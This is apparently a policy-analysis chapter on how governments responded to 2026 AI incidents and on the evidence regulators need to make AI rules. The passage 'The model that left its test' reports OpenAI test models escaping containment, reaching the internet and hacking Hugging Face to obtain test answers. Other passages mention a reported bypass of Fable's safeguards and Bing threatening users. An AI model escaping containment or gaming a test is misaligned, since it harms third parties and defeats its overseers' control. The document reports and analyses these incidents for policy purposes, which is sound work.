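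Some officials lacked the means to use the detail. The letter cites a report that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not have access to Mythos. In a separate letter, Senate Democrats asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan by 1 July and complained that CISA had gone without a Senate-confirmed director throughout President Trump's second term.

### How good the evidence was

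Security specialists were calmer than officials. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, the head of a software security company, called the model a real advance but thought the official reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its use in practice.

The best public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make a program do something it should not. Anthropic had announced the two abilities together.

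The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a step up, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These findings mattered because they meant officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's own claims.

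The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and a big search with an older model might have found many of the same ones. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers already used other AI tools.

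The House members' letter led with the thousands of flaws, the less certain half of the claim. Their remedy was still sensible, because somebody has to check and fix the flaws whether a better model or a bigger budget led to their discovery, and better exploitation gives defenders less time. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double that of 2025. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4 per cent, so a typical flaw was no more likely to be exploited than before.

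### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. Missing evidence had little to do with the delay, which Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) attributed to disagreement within the administration over how far to regulate, and to the president's trip to China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed a nearly identical order.

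The order still marked a sharp change for an administration that had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, as Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to do three main things about advanced models:

- set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes;
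- develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them.

The order stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one without a basis in statute.

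On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its statutory powers over exports to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it had to switch the models off for everyone.

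Amazon's report of a way around Fable's safeguards apparently triggered the government's action, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government published neither the report nor the standard it had applied. Anthropic and the administration then negotiated in private for 18 days, and the models returned on 1 July.

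Keeping the weakness secret was reasonable, since publishing it would have helped people exploit it, but keeping the standard secret is much harder to defend. Companies cannot design their models to avoid a ban if they don't know which abilities or failures will lead to one, and outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was based on safety or politics. There was some reason to suspect politics, since the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year over military use of its models, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out.

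The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but its main argument is about what came next. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had agreed to the limited launch, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the system as a whole.

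Five Democratic senators complained in August that even a justified intervention can do harm if nobody can predict it. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports their claim that a Chinese AI company's share price nearly doubled while the restrictions on Anthropic were in force. Share prices move for many reasons, but customers might well hesitate to rely on a product that can become unavailable without warning.

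### The model that left its test

The next event caused actual harm and involved no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, and had weakened their usual safeguards to do so. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI, which published its first account on 21 July, said all the evidence suggested that the models were after the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

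Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it the week before, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI described in some detail how the intrusion happened, named the target, and listed its own remedies, such as stricter controls on its research systems. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also got into a few accounts on other services. It published the full technical report on 26 August, alongside reports from two independent research firms. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

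Officials received more detail in private. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing and Senator Mark Warner had spoken to OpenAI employees, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Neither the White House nor Warner seems to have published what they heard.

That same day, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Six members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent security audits by auditors accredited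 by the Commerce Department.

Both bills drew on text written before OpenAI's announcement, as two days would have been too little time to write either. The published text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the announcement. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the core of the FRONTIER Act came from a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old. Before the disclosure, Warner had also proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before their release.

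The incident therefore did not prompt these proposals. It may well be why two of them appeared on the same day and made the news, though the approaching August recess could also explain the timing. This resembles the pattern Kingdon described, in which solutions are already written when a problem that suits them arises. The discussion draft dates from early June, so Mythos is more likely than the escaped models to have prompted it.

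### Where matters stood in December 2026

More incidents followed, and on 6 August Lieu said that they made his bill more urgent, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). It does not appear to have become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main federal proposals on advanced AI as of 4 December, none of which had passed either:

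| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

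All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress passed nothing between the Mythos announcement and December, while AI models went through several generations.

Agencies that already had powers made more progress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Fifteen state attorneys general had also asked OpenAI for more information about the Hugging Face intrusion.

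By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month because both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Whether European law covers such tests is disputed.

An investigation is enforcement, the last of the six policy steps. The agencies could investigate without a new statute because they were applying laws that predated these incidents. But a consumer protection agency can only examine whether a company misled or mistreated its customers, so it cannot decide how securely a company must contain a model the company never sells.

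### Whether detail made officials faster

The dates make it tempting to conclude that governments respond quickly once a warning becomes specific.

| Event | Detail in public | Detail in private | First known response | Furthest step that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage report, November 2025 | Pathway, evidence, types of target | Technical traces, victims' identities | 13 days: a request to testify | Attention |
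| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Evidence, a general pathway | Most of the flaws; classified briefings | 3 days or less: a warning to banks | Executive action, after 56 days |
| Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Almost none about the government's concern | The report of a way around the safeguards | 3 days: the export directive | Executive action |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | Pathway, evidence, a named target | Briefings for a White House adviser and a senator | 2 days: two bills | Bills, then investigations |

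The comparison gives that conclusion little support, at least with regard to public detail. The espionage report described a real attack, identified a suspected culprit and estimated how much AI had contributed, yet the response to it was the slowest and weakest. The strongest action came three days after a release, over a danger the government did not describe.

Private detail may have mattered more. Amazon's report apparently concerned a specific weakness in one model that was already on sale. That is close to a tactical warning, and the obvious response was to take the model off the market. Outsiders cannot test this explanation because the government has not disclosed its reasons.

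The four response times also measure different things. A committee can send a letter or a department can issue a directive at any time, but someone has to draft a bill first. Anthropic had informed the authorities about the espionage campaign some weeks before publishing, so their first response may have come well before the 13 days began.

Several other things changed along with the level of detail in the warnings. Responses became quicker over time, but growing alarm alone could explain that. By July, officials had also been through a hearing, several briefings and a dispute over export controls, and they already had bills prepared.

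The harm also differed. According to Graham, the espionage campaign had targeted foreign governments and global companies, and states have always spied on one another. It was new for a model to break into another company's systems without a human telling it to.

In June, the government asked OpenAI and Anthropic each to hold back a model. OpenAI agreed and soon received approval, while Anthropic reportedly refused and received an order. The companies' different responses may explain why the government treated them differently. If so, the order shows much more about how the administration deals with companies that refuse its requests than about how it weighs evidence.

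Rivalry with China both encouraged and discouraged government action. The Homeland Security Committee took up the espionage report partly because the culprit was Chinese, and its members spoke at length about Beijing. The same rivalry later gave officials a reason not to restrict American models for long.

Detail affected the content of the responses more clearly than their speed. The House committee based its questions on the figures in Anthropic's report, and the 35 members asked for a process to handle the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had announced. Neither the questions nor the request would have made much sense after a one-sentence warning.

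### The general risk or the latest incident

Responses this closely tied to an incident may leave other dangers unaddressed. The June order's framework, for example, covers only models that pass a threshold of hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping with biological weapons.

The framework also deals with models that a company is about to share. OpenAI said that the more capable model in the July incident was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Access before release would not have given the government access to that model. Warner's proposal would not have done so either, although he cited the incident as proof that the country needed it. Testing before release might have covered the other model that OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the experiment in which it escaped.

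A power to order a shutdown would probably have made little difference in the July incident, though it fits that incident better. An official can order a company to stop a model only after somebody has noticed what it is doing. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype without being told to. The test's containment failed, which calls for rules on how companies run dangerous experiments. A shutdown power might matter a great deal in a worse case, if a company refused to act or could not agree internally to do so.

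There is a good argument for starting with hacking. Officials had real evidence about it and much less about other dangers, and Amodei had advised the Senate in 2023 to treat nearer risks as practice for later ones. Government testers who learn to measure hacking ability can then measure other abilities. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that any threshold, published or classified, should serve only as a first screen, backed by tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. An order limited to hacking could be expanded into such a system. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

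The letter from 35 House members took the widest view. It treated Mythos as one example of abilities that could appear suddenly in any field, including biology and AI research itself, and asked for a standing process to spot them. It also asked the government to plan for a foreign or downloadable model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover such models because it relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and leaves out open models.

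Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how far downloadable models trail the leading ones in hacking ability. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model with its April abilities starting in October or November 2026, and no export directive could have ended access to it.

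## What evidence regulators must have before they can make rules

The United States still has no federal law on advanced AI. If Congress passes one of the proposals now before it, a regulator will have to write detailed rules and defend them in court with more evidence than Congress needed to pass the law.

### Why Congress needs less evidence than an agency

American judges presume that an ordinary economic law is valid when somebody challenges it as irrational. In a 1993 case about cable television, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Legislators do not have to give their reasons. Congress could therefore require tests of AI models because a catastrophe is plausible, without proving that one is likely. Judges are stricter when a law restricts a constitutional right such as free speech,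 which AI companies might well invoke.

An agency needs a statute that gives it authority over a subject before it can make rules about it. It must then usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them. The evidence and reasoning it assembles in the process form the rulemaking record. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the record does not support it. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must settle whether the agency has statutory authority before they examine its reasoning.

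In the leading case on this test, the highway safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because drivers could detach the belts. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this decision in 1983 because the agency had not properly explained why it did not require belts that drivers could not detach, and so had not shown a "rational connection between facts and judgment". A regulation is therefore hard to abolish as well as slow to make. President Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but he could not have revoked a finished regulation that way.

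Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without publishing its evidence.

### The benzene decision

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high doses. Turkish shoemakers who developed the disease had worked in air containing 150 to 650 parts per million (ppm). In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit in American workplaces from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It had not found that anyone developed leukaemia at 10 ppm, but its policy for carcinogens was to assume that no dose was safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

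In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workplace exposure to benzene set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Four of the nine justices held that OSHA first had to find that workplaces posed a "significant risk" that a new limit would reduce. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted with them because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance.

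Under the four justices' opinion, an agency could act without proof. It did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or wait for deaths, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The opinion gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well lead a reasonable person to act.

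OSHA might have met this test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposure would kill at most two out of 30,000 workers every six years. That is at most 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. But OSHA dismissed the estimate and argued that it had to choose the most protective limit anyway. The missing finding delayed the rule by nine years, until 1987, when OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm again, this time with estimates of the deaths this would prevent.

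The decision interpreted one statute on workplace safety, so it does not bind Congress when it writes a law on AI. According to the opinion, some laws on toxic substances require the opponents of a rule to prove that the substance is safe. Congress could likewise require AI developers who oppose a rule to prove that their systems are safe. The wording of this test in a bill determines how much evidence a regulator will need later, so people who warn legislators about AI have good reason to care about it.

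### The Pfizer judgment

European Union law includes the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists are certain of it. The best-known judgment on its limits concerns antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew permission for four of these antibiotics because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people.

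Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how little evidence there was. Denmark had already banned one of the four, virginiamycin, although Danish doctors did not yet use drugs of that class. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. A new study of live rats gave further evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee said the study added nothing new. Pfizer, the only company in the world that made virginiamycin, went to court.

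It lost in September 2002. The court held that authorities cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", but do not need "conclusive scientific evidence". They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as they can in the time available. Elected or politically accountable bodies then decide how much risk society should accept. They may depart from their scientists' advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The court also gave weight to the fact that resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread.

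Both courts wanted evidence of a real risk and accepted uncertainty about its size. The European court gave the authorities more discretion, letting them act even when a full assessment was impossible, while three of the American justices wanted OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The comparison is not exact, because the Council is closer to a legislature than OSHA is. That also means a European legislator may have to defend the science behind a measure in a way that Congress does not.

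A regulator who cited only the 2023 extinction statement would probably lose in both courts, because the statement contains no assessment of the risk. Trials showing that AI helped novices with laboratory work would be a much stronger basis for a rule, even if nobody had yet used AI in an attack.

### An imagined rule on biological testing

Suppose Congress lets an agency require tests of AI models if the tests are reasonably necessary to reduce a significant risk of mass casualties. The agency proposes a rule requiring developers to run a trial before they release a powerful new model. Novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks, with half the novices using the model and half using only a search engine, and the developer would give the agency the results. The law, the rule and the figures below are invented.

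| Part of the record | What the agency would need to show | What it could keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Some attackers fail for lack of expertise, and a model could supply it | Which pathogens and which laboratory steps |
| Evidence | Results from existing trials, with the number of people, the scores and the margin of error | The exact questions and the models' answers |
| Remedy | Trials find dangerous models that cheaper tests miss, and developers can act on the results | Weaknesses in particular models' safeguards |
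| Cost | The price of a trial, the number of models and the length of any delay | Individual companies' finances and release plans |

The agency's record would have to address evidence against the rule, though it would not have to predict when the first attack will happen. Companies would cite RAND's 2024 study, in which AI made no significant difference to attack plans. The agency could reply that the study was small and tested models that are now obsolete. It could also cite Anthropic's 2025 trial, which had more worrying results, but it would need the trial's underlying scores as well as the published ratio.

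The seatbelt case suggests that the agency would also have to explain why it chose trials with people over obvious alternatives, such as automated tests of the models or stricter checks on DNA orders. A person who warns the agency can help by comparing remedies as well as describing the danger.

Whether the agency must weigh costs against benefits depends on its statute. The benzene decision left that question open for OSHA, and a year later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that OSHA had set without such a comparison. An agency would be wise to make one anyway. Suppose a trial costs $3 million and developers release 12 powerful models a year, so that trials cost $36 million a year. Suppose also that an attack would kill 10,000 people and the agency values each life at $10 million, which puts the loss at $100 billion. If trials would prevent a fifth of the attacks that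 AI would otherwise make possible, they justify their cost when AI adds at least 0.18 percentage points, or about one in 560, to the yearly chance of such an attack.

The threshold is very sensitive to delay. If waiting for the trials also costs the economy $500 million a year, it rises to about 2.7 per cent, or one in 37. The agency could reasonably put more effort into finding out how long the trials take than into refining its estimate of the death toll.

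Confidentiality also has limits, because people cannot comment usefully on evidence they have not seen and would probably challenge a rule that rested mainly on secret tests. In the Pfizer case, the European court refused to treat one committee's analysis of the rat study as proper scientific advice, partly because the committee was not independent and did not publish its analyses. An AI regulator could publish the design and results of the trials, much as Casagrande described his tests in 2023, let independent experts with security clearances check the rest, and give a court the sensitive material under seal.

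### Who puts evidence in the record

Anyone can add to an American rulemaking record by sending a comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments and left out more than 10,000 that were too short to contain much, most of them from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns, which earlier research had found to have little measurable influence on final rules.

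Companies cited fewer sources in their comments to regulators than most other organisations did. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as their members did.

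Counting citations doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, and it would miss a company's description of its own unpublished tests. But if companies have the best data on their models and don't submit it, a regulator must get that data another way. Much of the cited research was also very new. About 42 per cent of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which no journal had yet reviewed. An agency may have to rely on preprints when models change faster than journals publish, but opponents of a rule will argue in court that it rests on unreviewed work.

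Detailed comments seem worth writing. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued data and technical recommendations. But an agency that cites a comment has not necessarily accepted it. In an analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it.

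### The argument over waiting for evidence

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. A legislature does not have to prove such a risk, but the bill's critics wanted legislators to meet something like the standard that courts set for an agency. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science".

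Newsom also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, singles out models by size too, so he was evidently willing to give way on that point when the duties were lighter.

Shortly after the veto debate, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" to address it. They proposed that researchers list the possible risks, measure how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and draw up plans for different circumstances. A strict law based on a mistaken idea of the risk could block useful products and leave the actual risk untouched.

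*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent might use the document in court. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth flight.

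Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. Food law has both, since it bans some ingredients and requires labels that list the others. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

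A legislator who says there is too little evidence to ban a model has no obvious reason to oppose a law requiring its developer to publish test results. Similarly, the benzene opinion recommended that if OSHA was unsure where to set the limit, it could require monitoring and medical tests below that limit and use the results to tighten the rule later.

The distinction between process and substantive rules is not always clear, however. Casper and colleagues call the downside of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That may be true of registering a model, but the trials in the imagined rule are also process regulation, and delay could make them expensive. A rule requiring a model to pass the trial before release would be substantive. Opponents of disclosure can reasonably fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones, although, as Casper and colleagues answer, this would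 happen only if the results persuaded people.

They also compare demands for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by 1965 doctors had studied many people who had died from smoking, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and so has no victims to study.

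The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article objected only to highly committal policies, and it called for incident reporting and a registry of models. Five of its authors, including Bommasani, then worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report treated modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the report's immediate priorities were transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Casper and colleagues had also proposed.

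### State laws that make developers produce the detail

SB 53 largely follows that approach. A developer has to disclose how it manages a model's dangers even if no one has proved that the model is dangerous. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the law requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and that certain developers must also publish a report before they release a new model and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk.

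The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the definition also specifies how that harm would come about, covering models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human involvement, or escape the control of their developer or user.

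The law is much vaguer about probability. It gives no figure for a "material" risk, so one company might report a danger with a one in a thousand chance while another ignores it. Companies can't yet estimate such chances reliably, so a figure would not help much. But the state can at least compare their assessments and ask why they differ.

New York and Illinois have adopted much the same definitions and duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended after passing it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois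 Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.

The main advance in Illinois's SB 315 is that it requires annual outside audits, starting in 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required such audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the Illinois penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for companies of that size. Developers must publish the audit reports but may redact them, so that the public learns whether a company passed without learning how to get around its security.

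The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to American securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. This approach works less well for a pandemic, because the people at risk have not chosen to buy anything. The law also covers models that developers use only internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), which may prove more valuable. The more capable model in OpenAI's July 2026 incident was an internal model of this kind.

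### The European Union's broader test

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. *Recital 110* of the Act, which explains the definition, gives examples ranging from major accidents to false or discriminatory content.

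| Law | What counts as the danger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed pathways | Nobody routinely |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Nobody routinely |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Foreseeable large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The European Commission |

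The broad European definition can cover dangers nobody foresaw when the law passed, but it gives developers less guidance on what to look for. A company could fill its assessment with well-understood problems such as biased answers and say little about weapons. Regulators therefore need the power to ask for more, which the European Commission has.

Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. It received information from developers and discussed how they could improve. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, test the models, order developers to reduce a risk, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes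 that the Commission can also have independent experts evaluate a model, with access to its source code.

These powers address the difficulty Casper and colleagues describe, because the Commission does not have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. A warning too general to justify a fine may still justify a request for documents, which may then supply the missing detail.

The European Commission must still be able to defend its conclusions. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets a developer see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before any fine. The act also protects confidential information. If the Commission opens the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that Bloomberg reported in December, they will be an early test of how much evidence it needs.
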